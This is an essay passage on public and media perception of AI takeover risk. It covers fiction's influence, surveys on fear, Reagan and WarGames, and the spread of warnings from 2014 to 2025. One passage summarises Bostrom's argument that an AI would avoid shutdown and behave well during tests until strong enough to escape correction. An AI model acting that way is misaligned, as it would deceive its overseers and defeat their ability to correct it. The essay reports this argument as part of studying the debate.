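| *2001* | No | No | One survivor |
| *Colossus* | No | No | No |
| *The Terminator* | Yes | No | Yes |

The symbols appear in fiction, but less consistently than the trivializing argument requires. Malice fits the films least well. Interviewing Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, in 2018, the writer Sam Harris dismissed "the Hollywood scenario" in which machines become "spontaneously malicious". Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. In neither *The Terminator* nor *2001* do machines become spontaneously malicious. People who retold the films, including some who wanted to warn the public, added the malice and then attributed it to Hollywood.

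The human victory in the Terminator films distorts the risk, and the reason is commercial. skluug notes that the war with Skynet is a roughly fair fight because there would be no film if people had no chance. I. J. Good argued that the contest would not be fair at all after an intelligence explosion.

### How people came across the idea

Researchers have only recently measured how familiar the public is with takeover stories. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. The survey is based on Cave and Dihal's classification of English-language stories about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear of what the hope might become. Living forever could mean losing one's humanity, a life of ease could make people obsolete, and perfect machine companions could alienate people from one another. The hope of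 dominating enemies is paired with the fear of an uprising, in which the machines people built to gain power turn on them.

Of those surveyed, 44% had heard in the media or in conversation that AI might make computers more powerful than people. Only the ideas that AI might make life easier (53%) and that people might rely too much on machines (55%) were better known. The question did not separate films from news or gossip. When 622 respondents described AI as they would to a friend, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 people (about 2%) mentioned fiction. Every title they gave was a film or a television series.

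In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% named a science-fiction portrayal, including 35 people who named Skynet or the Terminator. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers".

Fiction comes up much more often when people have to imagine a disaster. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half conducted before the release of ChatGPT and half after. Fifty students mentioned science fiction without prompting, and about a third used a title as shorthand for a whole scenario ("Like the Matrix!"). One student who had never seen *The Terminator* said that it had influenced him anyway. The method probably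 explains the contrast with the British and American figures, since the interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and the interviewer asked each student to describe a very bad future.

These results make it plausible that most people got their picture of takeover from fiction, at least in recent years. They can't show how people came across the idea in 1955 or 1985, when newspapers were also using "Frankenstein" in headlines about computers. There seems to be no survey from those decades that included this question.

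### Does science fiction frighten people?

Watching *The Terminator* might make people more afraid of machines, lead them to fear the wrong thing about machines, or lead them to laugh at a scientist who sounds like the film. Most of the research is about fear, and writers on the subject often don't distinguish these effects, even though fear would amplify a warning about takeover and ridicule would attenuate it.

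Liang and Lee analysed answers from 1,541 American adults to the May 2015 Chapman Survey of American Fears. Respondents rated their fear of four things, including artificial intelligence and robots that make their own decisions, and about 26% counted as afraid or very afraid. Keener viewers of science fiction were more afraid, but the correlation was only 0.06. After controlling for age, sex, education, income and employment, Liang and Lee found that viewing explained another 0.4% of the variation in fear. Their single question about viewing also covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so some keen viewers may have watched little fiction about robots.

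*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016), a survey of 379 older adults, found that the more film robots people recalled, the less anxious they were about robots. According to Penn State, the participants, aged 60 to 86, listed up to three robot films each. Of these, 160 recalled one film, 129 recalled two and 90 recalled three, so there was no comparison group that recalled none. People who like robots may also remember more of them. Robots that seemed human or deserving of sympathy went with lower anxiety, which suggests that we can learn little from how many hours of science fiction people watch unless we know which robots they saw.

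The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young described their experiment on attitudes to autonomous weapons in Good Authority, a political science website for the public. Supporters of the weapons accuse activists, who call them "killer robots", of exploiting films to scare the public. Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, so that they had fictional robots in mind when they gave their opinions. The researchers also tested whether the name "killer robots" changed people's answers.

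Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted fans. Few respondents gave films as a reason. Carpenter concluded from related survey results that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever they are called, but she thought the name affected news coverage. If so, a phrase from popular culture can influence one amplification station, the press, with little effect on the public.

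Both surveys of viewing measured attitudes at a single point in time, so they can't show whether films change attitudes or attract people who already hold them. Brewer and colleagues partly addressed this by reinterviewing 1,205 of their respondents about six months later. Science-fiction viewing did not predict any change in support for AI. Following technology news predicted a small rise, which they attributed to the mostly favorable coverage at the time.

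Watching science fiction was associated with growing support among people who followed a lot of technology news, and with falling support among people who talked a lot about technology. Together these interactions explained less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. Perhaps people use news and conversation to decide what a film means, though a six-month panel would miss any effects of films on its members in childhood. Present evidence suggests that science fiction increases fear slightly among its keenest viewers and hardly at all among most other people.

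### Fear of the wrong thing

People who worry about machine takeover and critics of the takeover scenario both say that fiction misdirects the public. Those who worry about takeover say films teach people to fear hateful, armed machines rather than capable machines with badly chosen goals. The critics say films teach people to fear takeover itself, which distracts them from biased algorithms, lost jobs and misinformation.

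The complaint about hatred and guns has some indirect support. Cave and colleagues suggest that people who picture AI as a robot will tend to worry about armed machines, and 25% of the descriptions they collected mentioned robots. In the American survey, 554 of 1,936 people mentioned them. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who picture robots are worse at understanding an argument about goals. skluug would add that a viewer who has understood the plot of *The Terminator* already knows the outline of that argument, which is that machines may become more powerful than people and may not share human aims.

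The evidence on whether fiction distracts people from nearer problems with AI is mixed. Vicsek and Pinter found that the Budapest students described uprisings and machine dictatorships in detail and said much less about nearer problems, especially before ChatGPT. But the interviewers had asked them to describe a very negative future, which invites talk of catastrophe, and half of these students had little experience of AI to draw on. Those interviewed after ChatGPT's release raised misinformation, unfair automated decisions and jobs more often.

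Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines portraying AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present problems. This is reasonable evidence that a warning about takeover doesn't drive out other concerns, at least in the short run. However, reading headlines is much briefer exposure than a lifetime of watching films, and the headlines were news rather than fiction.

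### Do people dismiss a warning that sounds like a film?

Examples of people using fiction to dismiss the risk are easy to find. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided AI safety advocates into those with addressable concerns and "people who saw Terminator too many times". By attributing the second group's concerns to a film, Green avoids discussing their reasons.

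Outright dismissal seems less common among the public. In a British survey by Cave and colleagues, 30% of respondents thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people, and 16% thought it unlikely. About 45% were concerned about the prospect and 7% were excited. These results weaken the premise that people regard takeover as mere entertainment, though some respondents may have thought computers could become "more powerful than us" without anyone losing control of them.

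The Budapest interviews give a better idea of how people interpret the fiction. Only six of the 60 students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Most thought that the films exaggerate something true. Students typically thought the worst might happen in 100 to 200 years. This is a mild kind of attenuation, because someone can accept that a danger is possible and still see no reason to act when it seems so distant. Fiction may not be the cause, since someone who had read only Good's paper could also reject his date and think that ultraintelligent machines were two centuries away.

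A few students instead became more favorable to AI because they thought the films were too negative, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. They add that people may dismiss real concerns because those concerns resemble science-fiction plots, which is the trivializing argument. They present this as an implication of their interviews and did not test it.

In 2023 American pollsters asked people whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a follow-up survey, 31% disagreed and then explained why. Of these, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. About ten people (2.9%) mentioned science fiction.

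If films had made the idea ridiculous, more than ten people would probably have mentioned them. But people often don't know why they believe what they do, and someone can find an idea silly because of a film without thinking of the film. Some of the objections, such as the claim that AI cannot do harm without feelings or a mind of its own, could have come from films. The survey therefore counts against the strongest version of the argument but cannot rule out an influence that respondents didn't notice.

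Warnings about extinction perform badly in tests of political messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group among the 1,063 people tested, while jobs and children were the strongest. The paper attributes the weakness to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of any connection to their own lives. These obstacles would hamper warnings about takeover even if there were no films about it.

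One experiment comes close to testing whether resembling fiction harms a warning. As Brewer and colleagues describe it, Bingaman and others showed participants a text presenting AI as either a source of progress or a danger out of control, together with pictures of either friendly robots or menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. People who saw the alarming text with the menacing pictures supported AI least. If the menacing pictures had made the warning look silly, they should have weakened its effect, but they seem to have strengthened it. However, the researchers measured support for AI, and a participant could turn against AI without finding the warning's author credible.

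People absorbed in science fiction may also be more likely to believe in unlikely technologies. In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 Americans about uploading minds to computers and making other planets habitable, neither of which is currently possible. Those who felt most immersed when they watched science fiction were more likely to think that people would develop both. Enthusiasts for the technologies may simply enjoy the films more, but the result doesn't fit the assumption that ideas become less believable after they appear in Hollywood films.

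### Reasoning from fictional evidence

In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), Yudkowsky argued that people treat stories of any kind as though they were observations. A debate about AI that begins with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* begins with events that a writer invented because they made a good story.

In probability theory, an observation should change a person's odds on a claim in proportion to how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Hollywood would probably have made *The Terminator* whether or not a takeover was coming, so the film is about equally probable either way. Someone who gave a takeover even odds before the film should therefore give it about even odds afterward.

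Yudkowsky also thought that stories do damage even when everybody knows they are fiction, because they determine which possibilities people discuss. He compared this to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever figure is at hand and adjust too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. In the same way, people who start from a robot war might ask whether the robots would win and never consider machines that could take over without one. The comparison is suggestive, but it extends a finding about numerical estimates to stories.

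If a film is no evidence that machines will turn on people, it is also no evidence that they won't, so Green's joke is as much a fallacy as a fear based on Skynet. The one exception is a film whose makers consulted an expert, as Kubrick did. A viewer who finds this out learns a little about what the expert believed, though the expert's own words are better evidence.

### Two films at Camp David

*WarGames* opened in June 1983, and Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David that weekend. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games dials into the machine that controls American nuclear missiles and starts what he takes to be a game. The machine keeps playing after he wants to stop, and tries to launch the real missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of American cyber warfare, that a few days later Reagan described the plot to a meeting of officials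 and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey told Reagan a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

Kaplan also reports that the film's screenwriters had asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, whether such a break-in was plausible. Ware had published a warning about the security of shared computers in 1967. He told them that an outsider could get in if an officer left a line open to work from home. Ware's warning took 16 years to reach a president who would act on it, and it reached him through the film. The film amplified an expert warning, and no one in Kaplan's account seems to have taken the danger less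 seriously because it came from fiction.

The directive had other causes besides the film. President Carter had issued a policy on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and in the summer of 1983 the press reported that a group of young people in Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. This real risk event and the fictional one in *WarGames* came within a few months of each other.

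Reagan had asked about the teenager in *WarGames*, and his officials answered that question with a directive that dealt with intruders. The film also contains Wiener's war-game example of 1960, but this part of the signal, about machines and their purposes, reached Reagan and went no further. In 1983 computer security already had experts, an agency and a body of secret reports to back up the film, while the control of intelligent machines had none of these.

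Forty years later, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain of the film, released in July 2023, is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among much else, required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Its definition of those models included ones that might evade human control through deception. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden, told the Associated Press that if the president had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

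Reed's remark is weaker evidence of influence than Reagan's question to Vessey. It allows that Biden may already have been worried, and he had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May, two months before the film opened. Reed also told the anecdote on the day Biden signed the order, when it could help attract press coverage. The remark does show that the White House was not embarrassed to connect a serious policy with a Tom Cruise film, since Reed would presumably have kept the comparison to himself if officials had thought it would make the order look foolish.

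The film *Transcendence* prompted four scientists to write a newspaper article warning about AI in 2014. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, thinks two asteroid films from 1998 helped build support for the search for asteroids.

### The people nobody surveyed

The argument that fiction trivialized the risk most needs evidence about the editors, officials, funders and computer scientists who might have passed the warning on, since before 2014 they had the most influence over whether it spread. Research on fiction and fear has instead studied students, older adults and representative samples of the public. The people in a position to pass on the warning had reputations to protect, and a professor who applied for a grant to study robot rebellion in 1985 had more to lose from ridicule than someone answering a survey.

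The only evidence about these people comes from scattered texts, such as Burck's article and the Asilomar report. In both, respectable stations used fiction as a label for an idea they doubted, but neither text shows that the label caused the doubt. Burck had Samuel's arguments against the idea, and Selman did not include films among the reasons he gave for the panel's mood. Someone who had rejected the warning on its merits would have found the same label convenient.

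Nuclear power suggests how much fiction can matter when people have no real events to judge by. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a reactor, opened in March 1979, and the nuclear industry complained that it was unrealistic. Twelve days after the film opened, the accident at Three Mile Island undermined that complaint. Until recently, no such event supported warnings about machine takeover, so listeners could dismiss them as science fiction with little risk of being contradicted.

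The claim would not be difficult to test on living experts. Researchers could send editors or grant reviewers the same sober warning, with a still from *The Terminator* in half the copies and a photograph of a data center in the other half, and ask how credible they found it. For earlier decades, a historian would need letters or referees' reports in which someone rejected a proposal or an article because it sounded like a film. Until someone runs such a test or finds such papers, the claim that fiction held back concern about takeover before 2014 remains an assertion, and the one experiment that paired Skynet with a warning is evidence, if anything, for the opposite.

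## Who raised the alarm after 2014, and who resisted it

*The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) seems to be the only study that applies the framework directly to the rise in concern. Neri and Cozman examined tweets from 2007 to 2018 to find out when and how people on Twitter came to associate AI with risk. People mostly saw the risk as existential, and this view became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman attributed the change to experts who had taken public positions, not to any disaster.

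Automated systems had already caused accidents that people could have taken as warnings. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, partly because of automated trading. In August 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Neri and Cozman cite both events. Neither did much to promote the idea of machine takeover, presumably because the programs were simple and people soon stopped them.

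Most of the ripple effects in the 1988 paper are harms, but Neri and Cozman point out that ripple effects can also be good or neutral. For AI, these effects included new companies and institutes, and Neri and Cozman count the White House's policy work on AI among the protective responses.

The study is good evidence that talk of existential risk rose soon after famous people began to speak, but weaker evidence that they caused the rise, because AI was also improving quickly. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that tracing how the message spread would require analyzing the network of users. Without that analysis, nobody can say which accounts strengthened the message and which only repeated it. A count of tweets also includes people who were arguing against the warning. For example, anyone who shared computer scientist Jaron Lanier's November 2014 essay attacking the "myth of AI" added to the volume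 of talk about AI and risk.

*Tweeting AI* (2018) found that tweets about AI were more positive than was usual on Twitter, and that lay users were more positive than experts. When people discussed the dangers of AI, they increasingly meant extinction, but most discussion of AI was not about its dangers.

### One argument and its famous readers

Two of the most substantial warnings of 2014 came before the jump. Four scientists published a newspaper article in May, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published the book *Superintelligence* that summer.

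Bostrom supplied the reasoning that I. J. Good had left out in 1965, when he said only that an ultraintelligent machine must be docile. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can be highly intelligent and pursue almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee benevolence.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources.
3. A machine that understood its situation would behave well while it was weak, since its operators would otherwise correct it.
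4. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of how the machine will behave once it is strong.

In the framework's terms, Bostrom strengthened the warning's inferential content, which newspapers had usually dropped. He also gave the warning images, comparing humanity to small children playing with a bomb. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of British newspapers, Nerlich (2023) found this line in the *Guardian* and noted how common the bomb metaphor became.

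Most people met Bostrom's book through someone else's summary. *Apocalypse A.I.*, a column by Shermer that is sceptical of the danger, quotes the tweet in which Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Musk brought the book a huge audience, but people who read only his tweet learned how worried he was without learning the book's argument for why a machine might resist its makers.

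In May 2014, Hawking, Russell and colleagues used a new Hollywood film to address ridicule of the subject. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, they admitted that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but said that doing so might be the worst mistake in history. They compared humanity to people who receive a text message from a superior alien civilization, saying it will arrive in a few decades, and reply that they will leave the lights on. Their main complaint was that the subject was neglected, with little serious research under way outside four small non-profit institutes, which they named.

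Three of the four authors, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, sat on the advisory board of one of those institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as the University of Cambridge (2014) announced a few days later. Tegmark had just helped to found another, the Future of Life Institute. The article's author notes listed university posts and prizes but not these connections. The claim of neglect was probably still true, since the whole field employed very few people, but the newspaper left out connections that gave readers a reason to check it.

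The press also made the warning seem to be Hawking's. The *Independent*'s *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* named only him in its headline and put his photograph below, though Russell was the only author who had made his career in AI and had co-written the field's standard textbook. Even sympathetic readers added science-fiction imagery. The blogger Eugene Wei had quoted the piece in April, before the *Independent* ran it, in a post titled *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the AI in *The Terminator*.

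Statements in the fourth quarter were shorter and more vivid. In October, Musk told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like summoning a demon in the mistaken belief that one can control it. On 2 December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The following month, Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he agreed with Musk and could not understand why some people were unconcerned. Sophos (2015), the news site of a computer security company, listed the three statements in order and suggested that anyone unpersuaded by two of history's most successful technology entrepreneurs should consider Hawking, whom people called the greatest living physicist.

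A claim is more credible when several independent sources make it, but Bostrom, Musk, Gates and Hawking were not entirely independent. Musk was recommending Bostrom, Gates was agreeing with Musk, and both Musk and Hawking advised CSER, so a reader who counted all four was mostly hearing about one argument. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014, attributed the media's interest to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, and then turned to a survey of the most cited AI scientists. The scientists strongly expected machines to match people in most professions within the century, but thought it very hard to say when.

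### The letter of January 2015

The first large public statement by AI researchers themselves was much milder. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed a letter calling for more research to make AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind and the president of the AAAI, the society that had commissioned the Asilomar panel. Eric Horvitz, who had chaired that panel, and Margaret Boden, one of its members, also signed.

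The letter asked for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want, and it did not mention extinction. A researcher could support it while thinking a takeover very unlikely. The organizers left out dramatic claims to gain the support of experts, but some news outlets covered the letter dramatically anyway. CNET announced in its headline that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines". In the Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015) lists 15 outlets that covered the letter, including the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Wired*.

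Four days after CSER's announcement, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and he agreed with them. Musk had attended the conference that preceded the gift. According to CSER (2015), the Future of Life Institute organized it with CSER's help, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER, paid for it. Musk cited the researchers' expertise, and his fame and money made their concerns more visible. Their support was therefore not an independent check on the campaign, though this does not make their signatures insincere.

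Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that 37 research teams were to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation. Open Philanthropy regarded the call for proposals as an important step for a young field, but it was not a neutral judge because it was one of the funders. Samuel could answer Wiener in 1960 and return to his other work. The money had a lasting effect because, after 2015, some researchers earned their living by studying how to keep intelligent machines under control, which gave them time to examine the warning and a stake in people continuing to take it seriously.

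In a second letter, in July of that year, Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Journalists easily merged this danger with machine takeover into a single story about Hawking and dangerous machines. Nerlich quotes the *Sunday Times* report together with the remark about the end of the human race. But the two dangers are separate, because an army may remain in command of its autonomous weapons, and a machine could take power without any.

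### Why fame could stand in for an accident

A statement by a celebrated scientist can serve some of the same purposes as a risk event, because it has a date, it surprises people and journalists can report it as news. It also has signal value, since a warning from Hawking suggests that clever people have looked into the matter and become frightened, while an accident suggests that nobody controls the machine.

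Hawking's remark added little evidence to the published arguments, because he was a cosmologist with no inside knowledge of AI. Russell's agreement was stronger evidence, because he knew the technology and had a professional interest in its good reputation. The press gave Hawking more attention, so the attention each warning received depended more on the speaker's fame than on its value as evidence.

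Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they carried their authority from one field into another. He traced their statements from 2014 to 2018 into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debates. Neri and Cozman, by contrast, say that experts moved the perception of risk, but the two papers disagree mainly over whether someone like Hawking counts as an expert. Galanos's account fits the headlines better than it fits the January 2015 letter, which many AI researchers signed.

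Famous advocates also gave opponents an easy target. People can discount a warning by attacking the person who gives it, which they can't do with the wreckage of an accident. After Musk told American state governors in July 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization, some commentators decided that he was promoting himself. Quillette (2017) objected that this, even if true, would reveal nothing about AI safety. That is correct about Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on Musk, but many readers had only Musk's word, so his motives were relevant to them. The same article said that respected outlets had dismissed the warning as a fear of *Terminator 2*, which it called "dangerously lazy journalism".

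*Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard's reply to Musk's speech to the governors, is a good example of a message changing when a critic restates it. Howard wrote that people rarely spell out the argument in detail, and he summarized the basic idea himself as very smart machines deciding to treat humans as pets, as expendable, or as a threat to exterminate. Bostrom had spelled out the argument at book length three years earlier, and in his version machines need only a goal that humans get in the way of, not an opinion of humans. Howard's complaint is fair as a description of what Musk and the newspapers had passed on.

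The argument then became a quarrel between celebrities. That same month Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The New York Times was still covering the dispute a year later, in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). A feud gives newspapers a reason to return to a subject, but it also encourages readers to choose between two people instead of weighing the evidence.

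### Insiders, 2023

OpenAI, which Musk and others had founded in 2015 partly out of worry about AI, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, the most prominent warnings were coming from people who had built such systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and more than 1,000 people soon signed it. The signatories of 2015 had asked for research, so the call for a pause changed the value-related content of the message by implying that existing practice was unacceptable.

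At the beginning of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped make the new systems possible, left Google and spoke about the danger. He tried to keep people from inferring that Google was hiding something. He said it had acted very responsibly and that he had left so he could speak without considering the effect on the company. His resignation was still more persuasive than a tweet because he gave up a position to talk.

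On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and academics signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not include any account of how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed about the mechanism could all sign it. It contained almost no inference, but it made a strong value judgement and compared AI with two frightening threats.

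Journalists had to supply the missing explanation of how AI might cause extinction. Nerlich quotes the BBC's summary of the dangers the Center had listed: people could use AI as a weapon, misinformation could destabilize society, a few people could gain control of the technology, and humanity could become dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*. Only the last resembles machine takeover, since the others leave some people in charge. Many readers who heard that AI might cause extinction were therefore hearing about human misuse.

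The company heads' signatures alone do not show why they signed. Makers of a product do not normally say that it might kill everyone, which suggests sincerity. However, the statement also implied that their product was enormously powerful, and new rules might burden smaller competitors more than their own companies. A company giving up something valuable because of the risk would be better evidence of sincerity.

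The sentence spread widely, and in September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament. But some people who had spread the alarm now tried to moderate it. Martin Rees, another co-founder of CSER, wrote in the *Independent* in June that AI posed a pandemic-scale threat but would not "herald the death of humanity". The same person can amplify a warning in one decade and dampen it in the next without changing his mind much, because the message reaching him has become stronger.

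### The book and the statement of 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI since the early 2000s, and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its title had none of the hedges of earlier warnings. Bostrom had argued that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome, and people could sign the one-sentence statement of 2023 while believing the risk was only 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares said that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Such certainty makes a message easier to remember but also easier to rebut, since a critic needs only one good reason to expect survival.

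In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Other signers included Steve Wozniak of Apple, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

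Prince Harry, who signed the 2025 statement, knows no more about machine learning than Hawking did, and probably much less. But his signature served a different purpose. In 2014 a famous outsider's name served as evidence that the danger was real. The 2025 statement made public support one of its conditions, so signatures from people in opposing political camps were some evidence of that support. They were not evidence of agreement among scientists, which was the other condition.

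### How the news changed

Nerlich found more than 2,000 English-language news articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and interest rose noticeably from about 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, the first of them in 2007. She dates the rise in interest later than Neri and Cozman do, probably because of her search term. Hawking's remark to the BBC did not contain the words "existential risk", so an article that reported only that remark would not appear in her results.

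The best evidence of how ChatGPT affected media coverage of AI comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. Software labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described, which linguists call frames. The word "warn", for example, triggers a warning frame, which includes who is warning and what the warning is about. Two people then read 400 sentences containing danger-related frames, half from before the release and half from after.

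| Measure | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles containing a danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Sampled danger sentences in which AI was the source of the danger (two readers) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |
| Sampled danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (two readers) | 13%, 16% | 28%, 30.5% |

The share of warning frames tripled. Frames involving statements and leaders also became more common, which Ryazanov and colleagues interpret as a sign that journalists were quoting experts, executives and politicians more often. But alarming news increased mostly because there were more articles. The proportion with a danger-related frame rose by about a fifth, while the total number of articles rose more than sixfold. (The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which its own counts do not support.) Together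 these figures imply that articles with a danger-related frame rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380.

Much of the danger described in these articles was unrelated to takeover. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift largely to abuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams, and partly to worry about "AI risks" that journalists left undefined. Their data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so the statement explains little of the rise in warnings. They make no claim about cause, and they excluded paywalled newspapers such as the *New York Times*.

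A small number of people shaped this coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both Britain and the United States. They also review a study of 3,098 articles from four outlets over 11 years, in which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles. Metz also wrote the *New York Times* story that announced Hinton's departure from Google. When so few people relay information about a risk, one person's judgement about what is newsworthy can have a large effect.

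Even after 2022, existential risk remained a minor theme in news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI, 7.24% mentioned existential risks, while 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception. Existential risks appeared in less than 3% of all the AI articles collected. The share of harm articles that mentioned them was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa.

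Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risk somewhat more often (9.1%) than those on the left (6.8%). That gap is small given that a language model sorted the articles, and about 15% of the choices the team compared with human ones were plainly wrong. A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), shows the difference more clearly in American outlets. In articles about the safety and failures of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on loss of control and possible human extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems and guardrails that are easy to break.

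Right-leaning American outlets still wrote more about malicious use of AI than about machine takeover. Malicious use was the most common category, at 43.1% of their articles about AI's harms, and included complaints that the government would use AI to promote left-wing ideas. Left-leaning outlets also wrote a great deal about malicious use, but feared that it would help the far right. Warnings about takeover thus enter a debate in which each side already suspects the other of wanting to control AI.

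### Researchers who thought the fear mistaken

Many AI researchers heard the full warning and rejected it. Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 Asilomar panel, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet, not that it could never arise. Whether he was right depends on how long a solution would take as well as how far away the danger is. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move people to Mars without working out what they would breathe there.

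Some of the resistance had historical causes. *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a talk by Galanos, describes criticism from researchers in symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming machines with explicit rules. They were wary after past "AI winters", when funding collapsed. Claims that AI will soon destroy the world and claims that it will soon transform it both assume that AI will soon be very powerful. Researchers who remembered the collapse that followed the inflated promises of the 1960s had good reason to distrust both.

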